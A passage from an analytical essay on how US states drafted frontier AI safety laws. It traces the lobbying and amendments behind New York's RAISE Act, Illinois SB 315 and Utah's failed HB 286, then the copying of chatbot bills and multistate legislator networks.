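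Both sides lobbied in the months before Hochul's decision. In August the sponsors argued in a joint statement that RAISE was feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI (Gounardes, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, 2025). By November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, two industry groups that had failed to stop the bill in the Legislature, were pressing Hochul to reject it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure*, 2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that Chamber of Progress told her the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". It also reports that insiders thought a veto unlikely, especially after California had passed SB 53, but feared that she would weaken the bill.

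Both supporters and opponents of the bill raised money for Hochul. The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, held fundraisers for her. Lapowsky, who covered the negotiations for the news site Transformer, reported that Bores held one that raised $250,000 and that the American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York during the year. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Judging by the fundraisers, both sides thought access to her was worth paying for, but we can't tell from them why she chose the text she did.

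### The governor's text

In the second week of December, Hochul's office sent back a marked-up copy of the bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen the copy, that her office had crossed out the whole text and replaced it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill.

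The replacement removed the release ban and the distillation clause, capped fines at $1 million, and made the full duties depend on a company's revenue, so a company with a powerful model and few sales would escape most of them. "They just let China off the hook," a source told Lapowsky. The change probably mattered less than the source suggested, because the June bill would have covered a company such as DeepSeek only after it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models.

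A source, possibly the same one, saw little difference between signing the new text and vetoing the bill, because the large developers already had to obey SB 53. That is a fair point about the companies' duties, but signing the bill would let New York's attorney general enforce those duties and would keep them in force in New York if California repealed its law.

California's wording was also stricter than the June bill in a few places. For example, it set a lower threshold for a catastrophe and required a report on each new model. But it required developers to report far fewer incidents. The June bill required them to report the theft of a model if there was demonstrable evidence that the theft had raised the risk of critical harm, while California's wording required a report only if someone had been hurt as a result.

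In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit, since the June bill described a safety plan in five fairly general items, while the final law lists ten topics. But a wish for more detail doesn't explain the lower fines, or why she removed the release ban instead of defining it.

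Phillips-Robins and Singer think the governor probably chose the California model because industry was less likely to attack it. Their explanation is plausible, but Singer was a lead writer of the report behind SB 53, so he is not a neutral judge of that model. In Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies. Federal politics may also have mattered. On 11 December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, an objection that applies less to a copy of an existing law.

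Accounts differ on what Tech:NYC wanted. According to The American Prospect, one of its representatives said publicly that RAISE should look more like the California law. But Lapowsky's sources said that in private talks the group preferred some of RAISE's wording, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. Both accounts could be true if the group wanted to keep a few of RAISE's clauses. Tech:NYC welcomed the result. In *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, Samuels praised the coordination and thanked Hochul.

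### What the sponsors won back

The talks stalled at first, because Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators wouldn't accept it. They then agreed to keep the California text as the base and add to it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed on 19 December, a day before her deadline. The legislators got four main changes:

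- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and must do so once they reasonably believe one has happened.
- Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk. California's law asks how it "approaches" them.
- Repeat violations can cost $3 million. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write rules.

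The 72-hour deadline came from the June bill, but it now applies to California's much shorter list of incidents. The changes in wording may help the attorney general challenge a vague framework. The office is the most important addition to the June bill. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it every two years, and a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Developers also pay the office's costs, and one that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. There is no public account of which side proposed the office.

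In her memo, Hochul called the agreed changes "certain clarifications", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The chapter amendment, available from the New York State Senate, repeals the entire article the June bill created and replaces it with a new one. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

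The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days too late to prevent the first version from taking effect. On a plain reading, New York briefly had a release ban with fines of up to $30 million.

The bill changed so quickly that it also confused people whose job was to explain it. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in December that the act required a yearly independent audit, but the sponsors had removed that requirement six months earlier. In May 2026 Gounardes tried to restore outside checks with a separate bill on third-party verification, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois lawmakers soon wrote a yearly audit requirement into law.

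### Did Bores's expertise replace outside drafters?

Bores's technical training helped. He could argue about training costs and distillation without an adviser, and he could tell when a company was wrong to call something impossible. When Labenz thought the bill did not cover models used only inside a company, Bores pointed to the definition of "deploy", which included a developer's own use, a point many readers would have missed.

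But much of the bill still came from outside his office. He deliberately took its structure from SB 1047 and its main duties from the companies' pledges, and he revised it through repeated rounds of company comments. He had also copied a California law exactly in an earlier bill on employees' inventions, because technology companies dislike following different rules in each state, and they supported that bill. He told Labenz that he was not "the foremost safety researcher" and wanted the RAISE Act to leave some judgements to people who do that work every day. A technically trained member can judge outsiders' proposals on his own, which most legislators can't do, but he still relies on outsiders to supply them.

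Despite his knowledge, someone still needed to check the text. On the podcast he repeatedly gave the threshold as 10^26 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The bill correctly used operations, the calculations done in training. His error was only a slip of the tongue, but in a statute it would have exempted every existing model.

Bores's expertise helped him even less with the governor. In May, Labenz had suggested softening the bill by requiring safety plans but enforcing less of what followed from them. Bores refused, saying the text already reflected many compromises. The final law is close to what Labenz described. Hochul could veto the bill, and the sponsors had no other way to get a law that year, so she didn't need to win the technical argument.

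### Power for the executive

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the June version of RAISE moved power from elected legislators to executive agencies. It argued that the Legislature never defined an "unreasonable risk", which left the attorney general to decide what the law meant and gave the public little say afterwards. Its essay gets some details wrong, including the harm threshold, which it gives as 100 million people instead of 100.

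The June bill let the attorney general sue but gave no agency the power to write rules. A court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, as courts do in ordinary negligence cases. The chapter amendment removed the reference to unreasonable risk and the attorney general's express power to seek a court order under the act.

The objection is stronger against the final law. The new office can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, and it is part of a department run by the governor's appointee. California's equivalent department can only recommend that the Legislature make changes. The deal that the governor negotiated gave New York's executive a power that the June bill had not, and the sponsors count this among their victories.

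The best argument for these powers is that the office can act quickly. Bores told City & State that AI policy might need to change "in six months, maybe in six weeks", and New York's Legislature usually finishes its session in June. The office's power is also limited. Its rules must serve the law's purpose of safety and transparency, and the law does not let it forbid a release because a model is dangerous. Starting in 2028, it must send a yearly report, including any changes to the law it recommends, to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the two technology committees.

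How well this works will depend on who reads the companies' reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither New York's law nor California's tells officials how to analyse them. The Legislature will have the same difficulty with the office's yearly report, and it may not have Bores, who ran for Congress, to help.

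## Illinois: two AI companies, advocates and two rival bills

By February 2026, when Illinois legislators filed their frontier AI bills, California had passed SB 53 and New York's governor had settled on a close copy of it. Two Illinois senators built on that work in rival bills. Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety documents. Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have required safety plans and incident reports. By mid-May both companies supported another bill, SB 315, which became law in July.

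### The February bills

The table compares SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, with SB 3261. It uses the text of SB 3444 and, for SB 3261, the descriptions in Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026) and Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026).

| | SB 3444 (Cunningham) | SB 3261 (Edly-Allen) |
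|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue; chatbot companies with at least $25 million |
| Documents | A safety protocol and a report on each model, as conditions of the protection | A public safety and child protection plan, as a duty |
| Size of a catastrophe | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | 50 or more people killed or seriously injured |
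| Incident reports | None | To the attorney general within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives were in danger |
| Liability | None for a catastrophe, unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly | Developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child |

To qualify for SB 3444's protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results with the model. It did not have to publish either document for a model that it expected to have much the same abilities and risks as one it had already evaluated. The bill had no penalties, so a developer that published nothing would only have faced ordinary liability law.

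Under a further clause, a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" law counted as complying with the Illinois one. Large developers already had to obey California's SB 53, so on a plain reading they could have gained protection in Illinois without publishing anything new.

SB 3444 would have given companies broad protection by requiring injured people to prove intent or recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't affect its liability when it does something highly dangerous.

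Cunningham's bill, SB 3444, also borrowed its wording. "Critical harm", "safety and security protocol" and the threshold of 100 people or $1 billion all appear in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The RAISE Act used those terms to define what a developer had to guard against, while SB 3444 used them to define what a developer would not be liable for.

### Who shaped the bills and who only took sides

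The best evidence that a company originated either bill is Cutinello's description of SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". This suggests that OpenAI brought the idea to Cunningham, but it doesn't show who wrote the bill's text.

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill in April and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The reaction was bad, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In May Niedermeyer told the Senate in writing that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor" and had merely been silent about it. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces both statements from the news site Transformer.

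Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to reconcile with Cutinello's description, because the protection was central to the bill. Without it, the safety documents were optional and a developer gained nothing by producing them. A commenter on Miller's post suggested that the bill was an opening bid, with the best possible terms to leave room for negotiation. That is plausible, and so is a retreat after bad publicity. SB 3444 never came to a vote, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

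Anthropic appears only to have supported the February bills. It backed SB 3261 and its House companion, HB 4705, by Representative Daniel Didech, but there is no public account of it writing either. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that SB 3444 was a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The evidence of influence is better for SB 315. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield and took part in closed talks. Edly-Allen told Moore that she dropped her earlier bill because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in those talks, but she didn't say whose red lines they were. The main loss was the child protection part, which Anthropic had supported.

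Secure AI Project worked on the text of California's SB 53 as an outside sponsor, and Illinois later adapted that text as SB 315. Dougherty describes the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, as one of the advocates "helping to shape" the Illinois bill. Wisor also campaigned against SB 3444, citing a poll by his group in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a WIRED report excerpted by Miller. As Wisor described it, the question didn't mention the safety documents a company would have to publish in return for the exemption.

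TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, is on record only as a critic. Its representative Jarrett Catlin warned in April that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier", and TechNet later objected to SB 315's audits.

### From an empty bill to a law

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. It was a shell bill and sat unused for a year. On 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its whole text.

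Much of SB 315 matches the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), another bill that Edly-Allen filed in February, although Transformer treats SB 315 as a renumbered SB 3261. SB3312 already had SB 315's title and sent incident reports to the same agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It followed California so closely that it proposed a public computing cloud, ILCompute, which SB 315 left out.

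The yearly audit proposal is older in Illinois than the coverage suggests. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* included one, and Didech had proposed one a year earlier in *HB3506* (2025). New York had dropped a similar clause by then or was about to, so Illinois legislators did not need New York's example to think of it.

In April a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on nearly 50 AI bills (Schweikert, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*). The hearings lasted nearly 11 hours (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*), or about 13 minutes per bill. The detailed bargaining over SB 315 took place outside these hearings, and its clearest record is the difference between the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, and the law.

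| | 11 May | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Who may audit | A third party that follows "best practices" | A third party with proven competence and access to experts in frontier AI safety; no financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted material as necessary | All material reasonably necessary, but the developer may insist on reading it on site and restrict notes and copies |
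| What the auditor reports | Any instances of noncompliance it identifies | "Material deviations", with an explanation of each |
| What officials can see on request | The full report, except where federal law requires redactions | A report with redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons |
| Registration | None | A yearly disclosure statement and a share of the agency's costs |

The emergency agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans all asked for changes. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* lists them together without matching them to particular clauses. Only the rules on who may audit have an obvious source. The Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. The new qualifications addressed his complaint, and he later became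 a co-sponsor. A company would have reason to want the confidentiality rules, and an agency the fees, but whether they asked for them is guesswork.

One change that deserved more attention than it got lets the developer remove trade secrets and security details from the report before the attorney general reads it. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing audit or a violated safety framework. If the removed passages show the violation, the state may have to sue to find out.

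### The argument over audits

TechNet's Ninia Linero told senators on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports similar objections from NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress. It responds that the 2028 date leaves time for standards to develop, and that the audit is modest because it only checks whether a company has followed its own framework.

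That reply weakens the objection, but it also means the audit can achieve less. An auditor can't check a promise as loose as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the Center gives as an example of companies' commitments. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to judge the risks themselves.

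The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford lawyers. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, nonetheless called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. He argued more convincingly that $500 million may come to look small as the industry grows.

Legislators made some effort to find out whether anyone could do the work. Didech said he had talked to House legal staff, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. He also said the House Democrats' AI working group had researched the market and found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms. His remark about legal staff is one of the few public mentions of staff work on SB 315.

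The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 sixteen days after the bill's first full text appeared. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists four Senate amendments, the final two of which went to the floor without a vote in the Executive Committee. Edly-Allen filed the last one on 21 May. That day the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill 52–5, and the House received it. The House did not amend the bill. A House committee approved it 12–0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. Cunningham, whose own bill had just died, became a co-sponsor.

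### What the law requires, and when

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Summaries of it disagree, so the figures here come from the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

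- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from its developer's or user's control

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

Dougherty gives the damage threshold as $1 million and says the whole law takes effect in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports the Illinois thresholds correctly but gives New York's as 100 people and $100 million in computing costs. Those figures come from the June 2025 version of RAISE, which New York replaced in March 2026.

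The split dates also left a small gap. From January 2027 large developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks, but Illinois doesn't require them to have a framework until 2028. California already requires one, so the gap probably won't matter.

### Why staff and companies like a text that already exists

SB 315 uses California's definitions and its ten topics for a safety framework. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations and disclosure statements come from New York. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists only three new provisions: the audits, a rule that risk summaries be machine-readable, and stricter conditions for companies that want to follow a federal standard instead.

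Reusing existing text spares staff the hardest part of drafting. No one in Springfield had to define a frontier model or decide how much computing power should trigger the law. Lawyers in two other states had already tested the wording, and companies had already accepted most of it. Staff could concentrate on the new provisions, and they seem to have done so, since most of the changes between 11 May and the final vote concern the audits. Sixteen days would hardly have been enough to draft the bill without a borrowed text.

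The companies' reasons are mostly cost and certainty. If state laws match, a developer can use one safety framework and one report per model everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic told legislators they would prefer a single federal law, but Moore's sources in the statehouse said industry would rather have aligned state laws than a patchwork. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary called the three states' laws "a de facto nationwide approach".

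Cunningham made the same argument for the legislators. He said Congress wasn't acting, and he believed that California, New York and Illinois together covered about 40% of the US AI market. He didn't explain the estimate, and the three states have only about a fifth of the US population. But the argument doesn't depend on that figure, because a company that sells one model nationwide has to meet California's rules anyway, and each matching law makes it harder to escape those rules by lobbying a single state. The template is still spreading. Connecticut's new protections for AI whistleblowers use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Wilson Sonsini.

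Lawyers disagree on whether the three states' laws amount to a standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The laws' definitions match, but their deadlines, agencies and audit rules differ. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audits leave Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two states.

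A shared text can also discourage states from adopting stronger rules. Kudon complained to Capitol News Illinois that the audits broke a principle "we set out at the very beginning", that three states would follow the same framework. His group had spent heavily against AI regulation in New York the year before. Once New York had adopted the weaker California text, the group could defend it as the standard and treat anything stronger as a departure. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab worried that "relatively modest" rules could become the long-term norm.

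### What gets copied along with the text

New York and then Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which had been narrowed in a bargain in September 2025. As a result, all three states require a report of a model's theft only if someone is hurt because of it.

The computing threshold goes back further, to President Biden's order, and reached Illinois by way of SB 1047. That bill's sponsors wanted a threshold just above the largest models of the time, and the leading companies have since passed it. The number may still be sensible, but the original reason for it no longer applies, and copying the number did not prompt anyone in Illinois to look for a new reason.

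Illinois sometimes chose the weaker of the two texts available to it. SB 315 returned to California's looser wording on what a safety framework must describe and left out the changes that New York's sponsors had won.

Adapting a text can also introduce new mistakes. The Act exempts whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests, but it refers to reports made under Section 30, which is about how the Act relates to other laws. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The 11 May text had no such exemption, so the error dates from the last ten days of Senate drafting. A judge would probably read the clause as intended, but an engineer deciding whether to report a danger might not want to rely on that.

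The section on disclosure statements has two more drafting errors. It sets a daily fine for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a statement, but the Act never defines that term. It also requires "the owner" to list major shareholders, where it should refer to the developer. The word "owner" suggests that the drafters adapted the passage from a law about another kind of business, perhaps through New York's very similar disclosure rule.

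Illinois fixed one weakness in the language it borrowed from California. SB 315 uses California's narrow definition of a protected employee, but it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

A state can easily fix an error like the wrong section number on its own, and no company has a reason to object. The theft clause is harder to fix because all three legislatures would have to change it. The first to do so would require reports that the others don't, which is what TechNet meant by an outlier. The Illinois emergency agency must recommend any updates to the Act in a yearly report, but the first report isn't due until January 2029.

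## Legislatures with few staff: company drafts, shared texts and AI tools

California's frontier AI text reached Utah a few weeks before it reached Illinois. On 20 January 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Utah's legislature is part-time, and such legislatures average fewer than two employees per member. Members usually have other jobs. Fiefia heads partnerships at the software company Domo and used to work at Google, according to TechBuzz News (2026).

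### Who did the staff work on HB 286

Two advocacy groups did much of what an aide or a committee consultant would do in Sacramento. Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's outside sponsors, "helped shape the legislation", according to TechBuzz News. Fiefia's announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (Utah Policy), credits unnamed AI experts and child safety groups, but the only organisations it quotes are Secure AI Project and Encode. The two groups also commissioned a poll in which more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill (Deseret News, 2026), and Secure AI Project supplied a one-page summary.

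The group's policy director, Scott Wisor, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt then helped Fiefia present the bill to a House committee on 27 January. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list one policy analyst and one secretary as the staff present. The meeting lasted 71 minutes and also covered two other bills. Ten people commented on HB 286, the committee replaced it with a new version, and the members present, including Fiefia, approved that version 8–0.

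The new version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), borrows competently from California's SB 53. Its safety plan has ten topics, as California's does, and its thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same. But it differs from SB 53 in several places, mostly by being stricter.

| | California's SB 53 | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer reports it only if someone dies or is hurt | Developer reports it in every case |
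| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Any employee of a frontier developer |
| Children | No separate duty | A child protection plan for chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |

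The first row is relevant to Illinois's later bill, SB 315. Secure AI Project worked on bills in all three states, so it very likely knew of the stronger theft clause when Illinois copied California's weaker one. The weaker clause may therefore have been a concession to keep the states' laws aligned, rather than something everyone overlooked.

The Utah text also has mistakes that a second careful reader might have caught. One section is headed "Transfer of frontier developer obligations" but contains nothing about transfers, so the heading is probably left over from an earlier draft. Another section bars every frontier developer from misleading the public about its risks, but the penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one could have broken the rule without owing the state a fine.

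### The White House's one-sentence objection

HB 286 failed because of White House opposition that had little to do with its drafting. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Officials had already spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had suggested no changes that would satisfy them, according to a source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

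Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which means holding it on the calendar without a vote. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that it never received a final vote. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March and died there, according to the tracker kept by Better Utah, an advocacy group that supported the bill.

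House Speaker Mike Schultz gave a fuller reason than the White House had, saying he could understand the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). This describes the bill poorly, because HB 286 put duties on companies and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful activity by the federal government. A better objection would be that weapons and the theft of powerful models are federal matters, regardless of who has to file the report.

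Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article critical of the administration, argues that the bill already met the published demands of Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. The bill exempted small companies, followed an existing state law and let Utah accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules. The argument is mostly right, though the child protection plan and the theft clause would still have given companies extra obligations in Utah.

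Meanwhile, another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, passed the House with Schultz's support. Utah's Republican leaders seem to have been willing to regulate a product that children use, but not the development of the models behind it. A larger staff would hardly have changed that, because staff can answer objections and draft compromises, but the White House gave no objection they could answer and no terms they could negotiate.

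### When companies bring the wording

Fiefia's helpers wanted regulation, but a member without staff can get the same kind of help from the companies that a bill would regulate. Bills on consumer chatbots are the best recent example. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 such bills in 34 states in 2026.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a bill that Oregon passed in March, but they added terms that companies would like. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service. That wording could excuse Meta and Google, which both offer popular chatbots inside larger products, from duties such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine and trying to prevent responses that encourage suicide. The bills also limited who could sue, and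 the strictest limits left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's part in the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators provision by provision.

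That could explain the resemblance without anyone handing over a complete draft. The dates suggest some coordination, because Nebraska's bill was in committee on 18 February, before Oregon had finished with its own. Nebraska's sponsor must have worked from Oregon's unfinished bill or from an earlier text that several states shared. This doesn't prove that Google wrote the exemption, but legislators in several states who receive the same clause from the same company's lobbyist end up with a model bill whether or not the company wrote it.

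*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June, including Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. These were not necessarily the bills that Transformer examined, since the Nebraska one had looked likely to die in committee. Advocates had their own model text, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products and has the backing of local groups in several states. A member could therefore have two finished drafts to choose from, each backed by a campaign, and no aide to help compare them.

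Chatbot bills deal with conversations rather than catastrophes, so they aren't frontier AI bills, but the lesson about definitions applies to both. An exemption for a chatbot inside another service looks like a minor technical detail, as does a revenue threshold or a narrow definition of an incident in a frontier AI bill, but each can decide whether the law covers the case people are worried about. Enforcement clauses are a less reliable guide to who wrote a bill. HB 286, which safety advocates helped write, also left civil penalties to the attorney general.

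### Legislators who draft together

Legislators can also pool their limited help. In May 2023 Senator James Maroney of Connecticut told a reporter that he planned to bring together colleagues from other states to work on AI. The group began with more than 60 lawmakers, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, and by October 2024 it had more than 200 from over 45 states.

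The Future of Privacy Forum organised the meetings of what became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), some sessions included outside experts and others were open only to lawmakers and staff. A bipartisan steering committee chaired by Maroney set the agenda. The meetings gave legislators with no technical aide access to experts and to colleagues who had already tried to write the same kind of bill.

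In a December 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the group's leaders also said they would release draft model bills by early January and take comments at online sessions. They added that a model written by some members did not imply endorsement by the others. This is a more open way to share a draft than having a lobbyist pass it to a legislator's office. But a model bill with 200 possible sponsors can spread a mistake just as far as a lobbyist's draft can.

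Critics of state AI laws soon attacked the Forum. In February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that it was trying to import European-style regulation, said that more than 90% of its money came from the private sector, and described it as a neutral facilitator. The Forum then withdrew from the group to protect its wider reputation. The funding figure counters the charge that government grants were paying for the project, but it raises another concern, because many of the companies that fund a privacy think tank have an interest in privacy and AI bills. Polonetsky did not name the companies in his statement.

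He also pointed out that Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, a member of the steering committee, had written his AI bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Members of the group could evidently still go elsewhere for a draft.

The withdrawal showed that an organisation that lends staff to legislators can take them back when the work becomes awkward, and the legislators have no say in it. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy began hosting a State AI Policy Forum in September 2025, also with a steering committee of legislators. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, describes it as a place for learning that does not aim to produce bills. Participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it. This rule makes candid discussion easier, but it also makes it harder to trace where an idea came from once it appears in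 a bill.

Fiefia belongs to a smaller network, a task force of twelve young legislators that includes Monique Priestley of Vermont. Future Caucus, which runs the task force, says in *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* that many state legislators lack access to deep technical expertise. Alex Bores and legislators in other states used a group text for similar work on frontier AI bills, without a host organisation.

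### Study bodies

A legislature that isn't ready to write a law can first appoint a group to study the subject. In Kansas, Representative Nick Hoheisel, a Republican, introduced HB 2592 on 29 January 2026 to create a task force on AI and emerging technologies. The task force would have reported to the Legislature but would have had no power to make rules. A House committee held a hearing on 9 February. The bill then missed the mid-session deadline for leaving committee, according to *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies*, Rowell's (2026) analysis for the Kansas Health Institute.

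Irwin (2026) reports in *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* that Hoheisel said he needed more time to work out who should sit on the task force. Two days after the hearing, Representative Sean Willcott described a second, informal AI task force to legislators. It has no votes and is meant to build members' knowledge, with help from state agencies, universities and companies. Committee members asked whether it needed more Democrats and people from more parts of the state, and how transparent it was. These questions are sensible because members without staff have few other sources for checking what such a group tells them.

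Rowell compared 16 bills and resolutions from 2025 that set up or proposed AI study bodies in 13 states and territories. Most gave the group 12 to 24 months, asked for a written report and allowed it only to make recommendations. That pace is a problem for frontier AI, because a two-year study that began when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 would have ended after California and New York had enacted their frontier AI laws.

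The working group behind SB 53 moved faster, but it had a large team of researchers to write its report and a senator with an experienced staff waiting to use it. A study body in a part-time legislature may have neither. Members can learn from its report what to worry about, but someone still has to write the bill.

### Chatbots in place of aides

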